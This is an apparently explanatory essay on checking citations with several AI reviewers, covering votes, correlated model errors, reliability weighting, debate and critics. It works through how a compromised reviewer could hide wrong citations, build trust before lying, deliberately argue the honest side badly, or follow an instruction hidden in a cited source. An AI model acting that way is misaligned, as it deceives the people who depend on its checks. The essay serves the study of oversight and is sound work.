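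By opening the four flagged sources, the checker would learn that the malicious reviewer's objections are mistaken, but not that the reviewer is malicious. An honest reviewer that flags 10% of correct citations would also raise four false alarms, on average, if all 40 citations were correct. The checker could reasonably conclude that the report is flawless and the reviewer a little strict, which is what someone protecting the four wrong citations would want.

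A more cautious malicious reviewer could flag two correct citations and the two wrong ones that matter least. Half of its flags would then be right, the same share as for the honest reviewer in the earlier calculation, but it would leave the two important errors unflagged.

The number of flags is some evidence of how strict a reviewer is. A reviewer that flags 30 of 40 citations is either very strict or reading a very bad report. But honesty depends on which citations the reviewer flagged, and there are 91,390 ways to choose four out of 40. To tell the perfect reviewer from the malicious one, the checker needs to know something about the 36 citations that each of them passed.

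## Does adding more reviewers solve the problem?

Giving the same report to other reviewers is one way to check the citations a reviewer passed. If a malicious reviewer passes a wrong citation, another reviewer may catch it. How much this helps depends on how the checker combines the verdicts and how often the reviewers make the same mistakes.

### Three reviewers and a vote

Suppose three honest reviewers each miss 10% of wrong citations, and the checker rejects a citation if at least two of them flag it. A wrong citation then gets through only if two or three reviewers miss it. If they err independently, the chance of this is

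3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8%. If all three always miss the same citations, the second and third reviewers add nothing and the vote misses 10%.

Suppose one of the three reviewers is compromised and passes every wrong citation. The vote then rejects a wrong citation only if both of the others flag it, which happens 0.9² = 81% of the time. It misses the other 19%, nearly twice the 10% that one honest reviewer would miss working alone.

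That comparison slightly understates the benefit of voting, because a checker who knew which reviewers were honest could ignore the other one. A checker who doesn't know and picks one of the three at random would miss 40% of wrong citations on average, far more than the vote misses.

A checker could also reject a citation as soon as anyone objects, or only if all three object. The next table compares the rules, assuming that each honest reviewer also flags 10% of correct citations. The malicious reviewer in the last column flags every correct citation and passes every wrong one. Each cell gives the share of wrong citations missed, then the share of correct citations rejected.

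| The checker rejects a citation if | Three honest, independent reviewers | Three honest reviewers with identical errors | Two honest, independent reviewers and one malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone objects | 0.1%, 27.1% | 10%, 10% | 1%, 100% |
| At least two object | 2.8%, 2.8% | 10%, 10% | 19%, 19% |
| All three object | 27.1%, 0.1% | 10%, 10% | 100%, 1% |

In the report with 40 citations, 4 of them wrong, rejecting every citation that any of the three reviewers objects to would catch almost every error but raise nearly ten false alarms. That may suit a checker who opens every flagged source, but an automated system that deletes flagged citations would lose more than a quarter of the good ones. This rule also lets one malicious reviewer reject the whole bibliography. If a citation is rejected only when all three object, one malicious reviewer can get any wrong citation accepted by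 not objecting. Under a majority vote, a malicious reviewer can't do either alone.

These figures assume that an attacker has reached only one reviewer. A vote offers little protection if all three reviewers obey an instruction hidden in a cited source.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

People who combine several models often choose them from different companies, expecting them to make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested that expectation using data from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions and the other with 71 models answering 14,042. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

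When two models on the smaller leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On the larger leaderboard the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

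Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. The measure also doesn't apply directly to citation checking. If the only possible verdicts are "supported" and "unsupported", two reviewers that are both wrong always agree. The reliability of a vote depends on how often the reviewers are wrong about the same citations.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that is closer to this. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree by chance. Two independent reviewers that are each right about 90% of citations would agree on 82% of them, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. The score is

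(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. If the two reviewers actually agreed on 91% of citations, their score would be 0.5. (The full measure also takes account of how much probability each model gave to each answer.)

Goel and colleagues calculated this score for 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate models made mistakes that were more alike. In another test, nine models judged written answers from other models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a Qwen judge accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions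 of the same questions.

An AI reviewer is therefore likely to pass mistakes that it would have made itself. The GPT models' leniency towards their own wrong code in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment fits this pattern. This is a reason to choose a reviewer that differs from the model that wrote the work, though models from different companies may still be similar.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides the closest evidence to citation checking. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, much as a reviewer decides whether a source supports a claim. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models err on exactly the same items.

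A formula from survey statistics converts this correlation into a number of independent votes. For *k* reviewers with an average correlation of *φ*,

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

With *k* = 9 and *φ* = 0.39, the nine models are worth about 2.2 independent votes. As *k* grows, that number approaches 1/*φ*, or about 2.6, so even a hundred such models would be worth fewer than three independent votes.

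The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. But identifying the best model requires an answer key, so a checker without one might reasonably prefer the panel to a model chosen at random.

When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. A checker who treats agreement among many models as almost conclusive will be badly overconfident.

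Choosing models from different developers did not make the panel more independent. The two models with the most similar errors were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli asked the models to reason before giving a verdict, their errors became more correlated.

The sentences came from a collection made to study disagreement between people, so some of the "errors" are readings that many people shared. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation. On the sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes. People's errors aren't independent either, and Kohli estimates that ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on these tests.

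AI reviewers also overlap more than human reviewers in free-form criticism. In the study of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, Kim and colleagues paired individual criticisms from two reviewers of the same paper. Both criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs when the reviewers were AI models, compared with 3% when they were human.

With a correlation of 0.39, a vote among three reviewers would miss roughly 5.6% of wrong citations, a little over half as many as one reviewer. To get this figure, suppose the three act as one reviewer 39% of the time and independently the rest of the time, which produces that correlation. The vote then misses 0.39 × 10% + 0.61 × 2.8% = 5.6%. This estimate is probably optimistic, since Kohli's panel gained almost nothing over its best member.

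### A second model or a second look

Two models that miss many of the same errors can still each catch some that the other misses. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written in Korean by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. One review by a fresh copy of Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by fresh copies of Claude found 42.7%. If Claude and GPT-5.4 had missed errors independently, the mixed pair would have found about 64%.

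GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer than Claude, rather than because it was a different model. On the documents where both could be compared, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding a weak reviewer for variety is harder to justify, because the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors depending on which runs Song combined.

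These percentages count every error that either reviewer found, as if a citation were rejected whenever either one objected. They don't show how many false alarms the second reviewer added.

*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), an earlier experiment on the same 30 documents, did count false alarms, but only for repeated reviews by Claude. A single review found an average of 2.6 of the five errors in each document and raised 5.2 false alarms. In another version, the reviewer asked questions about the document, a separate copy of the model answered as the document's author, and a fresh reviewer then looked for further errors. The two rounds together found 3.0 errors and raised 8.5 false alarms, so precision fell from 30% to 20%. The second round produced about nine new false alarms for every new error it found.

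Song's explanation is that a reviewer told to find new errors invents some once it runs out of real ones. In the pilot, some reviewers also began criticising the author's answers instead of the document. Pooling the findings of two separate reviews reduced precision further, to 17%. Some of the false alarms may be real flaws that nobody planted, but that probably doesn't explain why a second round adds so many.

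A better use of extra reviews was to run three separately and keep only the findings that appeared in at least two. This scored 0.393 on a measure that combines precision with the share of errors found, compared with 0.376 for one review. The gain is small for three times the work, as expected when all three reviewers are the same model.

### Failed checks that look like verdicts

The voting calculation assumes that every reviewer returns a verdict. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system where that assumption failed and nobody noticed at first. Its agents were trying to solve an open problem about error-correcting codes, which allow a message to be recovered when part of a transmission is lost. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked each claimed proof, and the system accepted a proof only if all three approved. If a model returned an error or an unreadable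 response, the system recorded that the model had not approved.

Together, the two rules made the system almost incapable of accepting anything, though each sounds cautious. Because of a technical fault, Claude returned no usable verdict on ten of the 12 claimed proofs that reached the three models, so the system would have rejected those ten even if they had been perfect. The stored result looked exactly like a unanimous rejection on the merits.

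Treating a failed review as an approval by default is just as risky as treating it as a rejection. Before auditing the data for *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song had counted 14 failed calls as reviews that found no errors. In a citation check, that default would make a crashed reviewer appear to approve every citation. Xu and colleagues recommend recording a missing verdict separately from a rejection and reporting it immediately.

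Their system also provides some evidence for using different models. Of the 12 claimed proofs, Gemini approved three that GPT-5.4 rejected, and described one of them as "mathematically rigorous, complete". A system that relied on Gemini alone would have announced all three as solutions. However, no expert has examined them, and a second run of Gemini might have rejected them too.

The system's memory created a separate problem. The system saved short mathematical results, called lemmas, for later agents to use, and it extracted them from reviews as well as from attempted proofs. Of the 93 lemmas it added, 24 came from reviews of proofs it had just rejected. A reviewer may refute a proof by working out what follows from its mistaken assumption. The system could then save the result without the assumption or the refutation, and a later agent would see it as an established fact.

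At least 21 of these lemmas later appeared in answers to agents that consulted the memory, and 174 of the 1,469 answers cited at least one of them. Xu and colleagues did not test whether this misled any agent. Some of the lemmas were true but useless, and the 69 that came from attempted proofs had not passed the check either.

The same thing could happen in citation checking. A reviewer of the blood-pressure paper might write that an earlier trial found no effect, and a system that condenses reviews into notes might save this as "the drug has no effect". Reviewers that consulted the notes would all start from this mistake, so their errors would be correlated even if their models were very different.

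### Who is responsible for the whole

An AI reviewer might also do less careful work when it is one of several. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of agents, all running the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how much weight to give each goal. Each team had a manager and eight programmers who worked on separate parts.

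The teams' programs caught fewer sepsis cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's behaviour in one team was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

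To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the agents' logs. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished sepsis program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for not acting in an emergency because others are present. In a statistical analysis covering all five Claude models, accounting for these three behaviours shrank the sepsis gap from 24 points to 4. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, and the link was much weaker in the news task.

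Having agents review each other's work did not reliably solve the problem, even when the instructions told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably solve it either. The most reliable remedy was to name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. Naming a lead without the written requirements raised it by about 26.

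These teams divided up the work, so each agent could assume that another was handling the rest. Three citation reviewers that each read the whole report, without knowing about the others, would have nobody to rely on. But if knowing about the others made each reviewer miss 20% of wrong citations instead of 10%, a majority vote of the three would miss 10.4% even if their errors were independent, which is slightly more than the 10% that one reviewer working alone would miss.

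All the agents in this experiment were meant to cooperate. Naming a lead addresses careless mistakes but not deliberate sabotage. A compromised lead would be very dangerous because it could change any file and overrule every other agent, whereas a compromised voter has only one vote.

### Weighting reviewers by their record

An equal vote ignores what the checker knows about each reviewer's past work. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, instead gave each agent a score that rose or fell with its performance. All agents start with the same score, such as 0.5. After each question, the system updates it as follows:

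new score = old score × (1 + *η* × contribution × reward).

The reward ranges from −1 to 1, depending on how good the team's answer was. The contribution is the agent's share of the responsibility for that answer, and *η* controls how quickly scores change. A coordinating model then combines the agents' answers, giving more weight to agents with high scores.

The researchers tested this on teams of five small models, three of which were told to introduce subtle errors. Scoring usually helped, raising the accuracy of one set of Qwen2.5 teams on school mathematics problems from 65% to 75.5%. An ordinary majority vote did even better on the same type of problem, which Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute to mistakes in working out what each model had contributed.

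The scores depend on a judge that can tell whether the team was right. In most of these experiments the judge was GPT-4o mini, a stronger model than any of the agents. When the researchers replaced it with a much weaker model, accuracy in one of their best set-ups fell by 54%. They acknowledge that it might be simpler to give the task directly to a strong judge. In citation checking, the judge would have to open the sources, and anyone who could do that for every citation wouldn't need the reviewers.

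Weighting also does little to correct shared errors. Even when Kohli used the correct answers to give more accurate models more weight, the panel's accuracy rose only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

Ebrahimi and colleagues' hostile agents misbehaved from the first question, so their scores could reflect it from the start. A malicious reviewer could instead work honestly until it reaches a citation important enough to lie about. Suppose three reviewers start at 0.5, *η* is 0.1, and each receives a third of the credit for every good review. After 20 good reviews, each has a score of 0.96. In the 21st, one of them gets a wrong citation accepted. If the judge discovers this and gives that reviewer all the blame, the reviewer's score falls to 0.87, still far above a new reviewer's 0.5. Four more good reviews would restore it.

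Weighting votes by past accuracy can give such a reviewer more power than an equal vote would. When reviewers err independently, and equally often in both directions, the best weight for a reviewer that is right with probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A reviewer with a record of 99% correct verdicts gets a weight of 4.6, and one with a record of 90% gets 2.2. A malicious reviewer with a 99% record can therefore outvote two honest ones with 90% records. The weighted vote always accepts the wrong citation, while an equal vote would reject it 81% of the time. If nobody opens the source afterwards, the malicious reviewer's record also improves.

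## Does it help to make reviewers argue opposite sides?

When a checker counts votes, a reviewer that found the decisive sentence has no more influence than one that missed it. Suppose two reviewers approve the claim "The drug works in adults" and a third objects, quoting the paper: "It did not change in older participants." By majority vote, the claim passes. If the checker reads the arguments instead, the third reviewer's objection can be enough to reject the claim, because anyone who finds that sentence in the paper can see that the claim is too broad.

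The main reason to make reviewers argue opposite sides is that no quotation can show that the rest of a paper is consistent with a claim, but an opponent can search the paper for a passage that contradicts it. One such passage is enough to show an inconsistency, and the checker only has to make sure that it is real and describes the same trial.

An opponent can also defend a correct citation. If the reviewer attacks the claim "worked in adults under 60" by quoting the earlier trial that found no effect, the opponent can point to the words identifying who ran that trial.

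The checker learns less when the opponent finds nothing. Suppose 10% of citations are wrong, and the opponent finds a contrary passage for 90% of those and for none of the correct ones. If it finds nothing, the chance that the citation is wrong falls from 10% to 1.1%. If there is a 20% chance that the opponent is compromised and keeps quiet about every wrong citation, the chance that the citation is wrong falls only to 3.0%. If the opponent finds nothing because it couldn't open the source, the chance stays at 10%.

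### Where the idea comes from

Economists and computer scientists have both studied when this reasoning holds. Milgrom's salesman, who could hide facts but not misstate them, had no competitors. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied what happens when several interested parties try to influence one decision. They found that competition isn't generally enough to bring out all the relevant facts if the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the decision-maker's need to know the subject and see through the parties' tactics. In the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica's version of this condition, at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is.

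One reviewer has to argue for the citation and the other against it. A checker who tells both reviewers to find as many faults as possible hasn't met this condition, because neither has a reason to defend a correct citation.

Adding a competitor can also backfire. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) showed in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosing evidence takes money or effort, each party may disclose less because it expects the other to disclose it, and the decision-maker can end up worse off. An AI reviewer told that it has an opponent might likewise search less carefully, much as agents in teams tested the sepsis program less often than agents working alone.

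Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) gave a reason in *Advocates* to divide the work even if nobody hides anything. Suppose an employer can reward an investigator only according to the final decision, and good evidence on both sides leads to the same decision as no evidence. An investigator who has found evidence for one side then has little reason to look for evidence on the other. Two advocates, each rewarded when the decision goes their way, both have a reason to search. AI reviewers don't work for pay, but they may still need separate instructions for each side. The AI judges in *Cherry-pick Override* often gave one-sided verdicts, then quoted the missing evidence when Xu asked for it directly.

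The strongest guarantees come from computer science. *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) considers a weak computer that hands a long calculation to two or more powerful servers it doesn't trust. The paper's methods guarantee the right answer as long as at least one server is honest, even if the weak computer doesn't know which.

A later version of this work, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), includes a method that narrows a dispute to a single step. If two servers start from the same point but report different results, the weak computer asks both for the state of the calculation at the halfway point. If the states match, the servers diverged later, and if not, they diverged earlier. By halving the remaining stretch each time, the weak computer can find the first disputed step of a million-step calculation in about 20 rounds.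 It then carries out that step itself to see which server is wrong. The researchers built a working prototype for Windows programs.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) applies the same idea to deciding which of two opaque AI models is more accurate. Checking a single prediction, such as how two proteins interact, may take an expensive laboratory experiment. The judge therefore asks two competing parties to report the results. If their reports differ, the judge runs one of the disputed experiments and accepts all the other results from the party that was right. A judge with only one untrusted helper would have to check almost every case to choose as accurately.

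### What citation checking lacks

These guarantees assume an honest party that makes no mistakes, and AI reviewers make many. In *Refereed Learning*, settling one disputed experiment is enough to decide whom to trust, because a party that is wrong once must be the dishonest one. But if two honest reviewers each independently misjudge 10% of the 40 citations in the earlier report, they will disagree about roughly seven, and each will be right on about half of those. A checker who settles one dispute and then trusts the winner is still relying on a reviewer with an ordinary error rate. To benefit from the disagreement, the checker has to settle all seven disputes. Even then, the checker will miss any citation that both reviewers misjudge, and there will be more of these if the reviewers' errors are correlated.

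The opponent also needs the same access to the source as the reviewer it opposes. If only the defending reviewer can open the supplementary file, the opponent can't check what it quotes from that file. But if both see only a search result that cuts off the sentence about older participants, an honest opponent will agree that the citation is fine.

Finally, the checker has to be able to settle each dispute. In the delegated calculation, the last step is mechanical, so the checker can carry it out. A dispute about whose trial a sentence describes is nearly as simple to settle. But if one reviewer argues that "worked" implies fewer heart attacks and the other says it doesn't, the checker has no such step to carry out and may side with whichever reviewer writes better.

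### One adviser or two

Several experiments have compared two ways for AI models to inform a judge who knows less than they do. In *consultancy*, the judge hears one model argue for one answer. In *debate*, the judge hears two models that may contradict each other.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate and consultancy with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters and consultants had read the story, but the judges couldn't see it, much like a checker who hasn't opened a source. Each judge chose between two answers. In debate, two models argued for opposing answers. In consultancy, a single model argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

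Both debaters and consultants could quote from the story. A program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly, and the judges were told to trust only verified quotations. The liars in this experiment were therefore like a reviewer who cherry-picks evidence. They could choose any quotations from the story, but the program wouldn't verify invented ones.

| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
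|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 drafts of each argument and choosing the one most likely to convince a judge. This made AI judges more accurate when two models debated, because the debater with the right answer gained more than its opponent, but less accurate when they heard from a single consultant. A checker who relies on one reviewer therefore can't assume that a more capable reviewer is safer.

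Khan and colleagues also read every transcript that led a human judge to the wrong answer. In debates, the most common cause was that the debater with the right answer made a weak case, usually because it chose poor quotations. In consultancy, the most common cause was that the judge failed to get the key quotations from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. An opposing debater can present those quotations without the judge having to know to ask for them, but only if it can identify them.

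An AI judge was still more accurate with access to the full story (92.5%) than after a debate (76%). Khan's debate judges couldn't read the story, but people checking citations can often open the cited paper. When they can, and the paper is short, reading it may be better than judging a debate about it.

Experiments with human debaters gave similar results. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman, one of Khan's co-authors, describes a study in which researchers hired members of New York University's debating team to argue about stories from the same collection. Judges answered about 84% of the questions correctly with debate, roughly 10 percentage points more than with a consultant. The debate transcripts were also only 68% as long as the consultancy transcripts, because judges who had only a consultant needed to ask many more questions. But after months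 of practice, the judges were still confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of the questions, even though they could have stayed undecided.

### When a single adviser is better

People usually have some opinion about a claim before they ask for advice. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied 68 people recruited online, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, as true or false before and after hearing from GPT-4o as a consultant or as a pair of debaters.

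Participants were right in 70.1% of sessions after a debate, up from 63.2% beforehand, and in 60.0% after a consultancy, down from 61.4%. Debate's advantage was 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream views and 4.7 points among sceptics, though the advantage among sceptics could be due to chance.

The consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment, which is not how most people use an AI reviewer. Rahman and colleagues published separate results for right and wrong consultants, which give these totals.

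| What the participants heard | Right beforehand | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A consultant arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| A consultant arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
| A debate | 63% | 70% |

A consultant arguing for the right answer helped people much more than a debate did, because in a debate someone always argues for the wrong answer too. If people responded to right and wrong consultants the same way however common each was, debate would produce more right answers only when the consultant was wrong more than about 30% of the time. Some AI reviewers are wrong less often than that. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, misjudged 18% of supported claims and 14% of unsupported ones in Leung and colleagues' test of citation checking. Someone with no reason to fear manipulation may therefore be better off with one decent reviewer than with a debate.

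### A critic that chooses its side

A checker can let the opponent agree when it finds nothing to object to, so that not every wrong answer gets an advocate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. One model wrote a solution and argued for it. The same model, as critic, then agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic, and the consultant defended its own answer rather than one the researchers had assigned.

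Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which penalises a judge for favouring one verdict. It starts from the F1 score for each type of answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For wrong answers, precision is the share of answers the judge calls wrong that are actually wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the judge catches. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for wrong answers and correct answers.

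Macro-F1 can distinguish between reviewers that have the same accuracy. In the report with 40 citations, four of which are wrong, a reviewer that passes everything is right about 36, or 90%. So is a reviewer that catches three of the four errors and raises three false alarms. But the first reviewer has an F1 score of 0 for wrong citations and 0.95 for correct ones, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.47. The second has scores of 0.60 and 0.94, which average to 0.77.

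The next table shows how much the critic raised each judge's macro-F1 compared with consultancy. The last column gives the share of each judge's correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem itself, based on a review of transcripts.

| Critic and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked for itself: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
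| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The changes for the last two pairs could easily be due to chance.

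Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge treats its objections as claims to check. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was about as accurate as the judge working alone. Those judges also checked less when they had a critic, and tended to summarise its objections as if they were evidence. Since both conditions failed in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show which matters more, and five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

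Where the critic helped, it mainly led the judge to accept fewer wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues call these mistakes "false positives"; in citation checking, they are missed errors. The false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while judges rejected correct answers about as often as before. On the programming problems, judges with a second consultant still did worse than judges in debate, so the benefit came from the critic and not just from having more to read.

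When Elasky and colleagues removed the two sides' later responses to each other and left only one critique, the judges who had benefited gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. A checker can therefore ask for a single independent objection and skip the rest of the argument, at least when the critic is honest.

In the three successful pairs, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's, so the checker could have done about as well by accepting the critic's verdicts. The judge is there because the critic might be unreliable, but these critics were mostly reliable.

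### An advocate, a challenger and an auditor

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared opposed roles with other ways of using the same effort. It tested them on 300 claims from AVeriTeC, the collection of real-world claims that Xu also used. Each claim came with a packet, usually of eight passages, that mixed the annotators' evidence on that claim with passages about other claims. Every procedure used the same packet and allowed no further searching.

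In their procedure, called a Tribunal, an advocate and a challenger separately propose findings about the claim, each supported by a quotation. The challenger looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. Ordinary code checks that the quotations appear in the packet. An auditor then reads the quotations, without knowing who proposed them or what they are meant to show, and decides what each one establishes. The code accepts a finding only if the auditor reads its quotation the same way as the model that proposed it. If the code accepts any findings, the Tribunal can issue a *certificate*, which is a verdict with its supporting quotations. Otherwise it abstains.

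The next table compares the procedures. Tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, are a rough measure of cost.

| Procedure | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One judge (Qwen 3.5 9B) | 186 | 3,754 |
| Majority vote of five readings by that judge | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal alone, with the same model in every role | 164 | 17,244 |
| Tribunal alone, with five other combinations of models | 153 to 164 | 16,510 to 17,876 |
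| One judge, overruled whenever the Tribunal issues a certificate | 195 | about 21,000 |

The Tribunal did worse than a single judge mainly because it abstained so often. With the 9B model in every role, it abstained on 132 claims, and the single judge was right about 63 of those. When the Tribunal reached a verdict, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the single judge's definite verdicts.

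The Tribunal did worst on the claims that most resemble "The drug works in adults". Annotators labelled the evidence as conflicting for 45 of the 300 claims. The single judge recognised seven of these, and no version of the Tribunal recognised any. The Tribunal could call the evidence conflicting only if its auditor accepted findings on both sides, which happened in just two of the study's 958 certificates. Assigning one role to find missing qualifications doesn't help much if the auditor rarely accepts them.

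Letting certificates overrule the judge worked about as well as the five-reading vote, with similar resources. The gain of nine correct verdicts is small, since just shuffling the passages and taking a vote changed whether the verdict was right for 8% of claims. The certificates also replaced seven of the judge's correct verdicts with wrong ones, and between six and eight in the other combinations.

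Unlike a vote, a certificate leaves quotations for a person to inspect. But Pavlíček and colleagues measured whether the verdicts were right, not whether the quotations justified them. In an earlier trial, the Tribunal corrected three verdicts, but when the researchers read the reasoning behind them, they found it unsound in two.

The choice of auditor affected outcomes more than the choice of advocate and challenger. Tribunals with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of claims, even when different models put forward the findings. When only the auditor changed, to a larger or smaller Qwen model, outcomes matched on 72% to 75% of claims. The Tribunal therefore behaved more like a second judge reading one quotation at a time than a contest between two sides.

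Choosing the second judge, the auditor, from another developer didn't make it more reliable or more independent. With Google's Gemma 4 31B as auditor, 77% of certificates were right, compared with 79% with Qwen 3.5 27B. Pavlíček and colleagues also measured how far the certificates' errors overlapped with those of a Qwen 27B judge, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected from accuracy alone and 1 is complete overlap. The overlap was 0.54 with the Gemma auditor and 0.43 with the Qwen one, a difference that could be due to chance. When each model judged alone, the errors of Gemma and Qwen 27B overlapped more (0.78) than those of the two sizes of Qwen (0.52).

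The Tribunal helped most when the Qwen 27B model was the judge and the more decisive 9B model was the auditor. The 27B judge often declined to decide, and without the Tribunal's certificates it was right on only 156 claims. With them it was right on 186, the same number that the 9B judge had got right by itself.

Pavlíček and colleagues also removed the annotators' evidence, leaving only passages about other claims. The 9B Tribunal still issued 38 certificates. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The packet included an answer that traced an unrelated news story to "a prank website called React 365". The advocate and the challenger both quoted this as evidence against the claim, the auditor agreed, and the Tribunal declared the claim refuted. The quotation was genuine, so it passed the code's check. In the same way, an irrelevant quotation could lead reviewers to reject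 a correct citation, even with two sides and an auditor.

All the models in this study were fairly small, ran in compressed form and did not reason before answering. The researchers also developed the instructions using the 9B model, which may have favoured it. Larger models with better instructions might recognise conflicting evidence more often. Still, the comparison with a vote is a good reason to check whether opposed roles improve results enough to justify the extra effort.

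### An opponent that loses on purpose

None of these experiments included a reviewer that deliberately argues the honest side badly. In the debates run by Khan and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues, one debater in every pair had instructions to defend a wrong answer, and judges often recognized that it was wrong. But the other debater always argued for the right answer and tried to win. Elasky and colleagues' critics gave their own opinions, and nobody told any member of the Tribunal to deceive.

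Suppose a malicious reviewer is assigned to attack "The drug works in adults" but wants the citation to survive. Raising no objections might make the checker suspicious, so the reviewer could object that the trial had too few participants. The defending reviewer then quotes the number of participants, and the checker confirms that the trial was large. The citation now looks stronger than before, even though nobody has mentioned the sentence about older participants.

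The checker would have trouble telling whether a debater had chosen poor quotations deliberately or through incompetence, because choosing poor quotations was the most common failing of honest debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Khan and colleagues also say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models, since the models they used had been trained in ways that encouraged honesty.

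Canetti, Linder and Wagaman note that methods like theirs often seem to work even when both parties are strategic, as long as the two have opposing goals. An attacker can remove that opposition by hiding an instruction in a source that both reviewers open. The reviewers would then appear to argue while working towards the same verdict.

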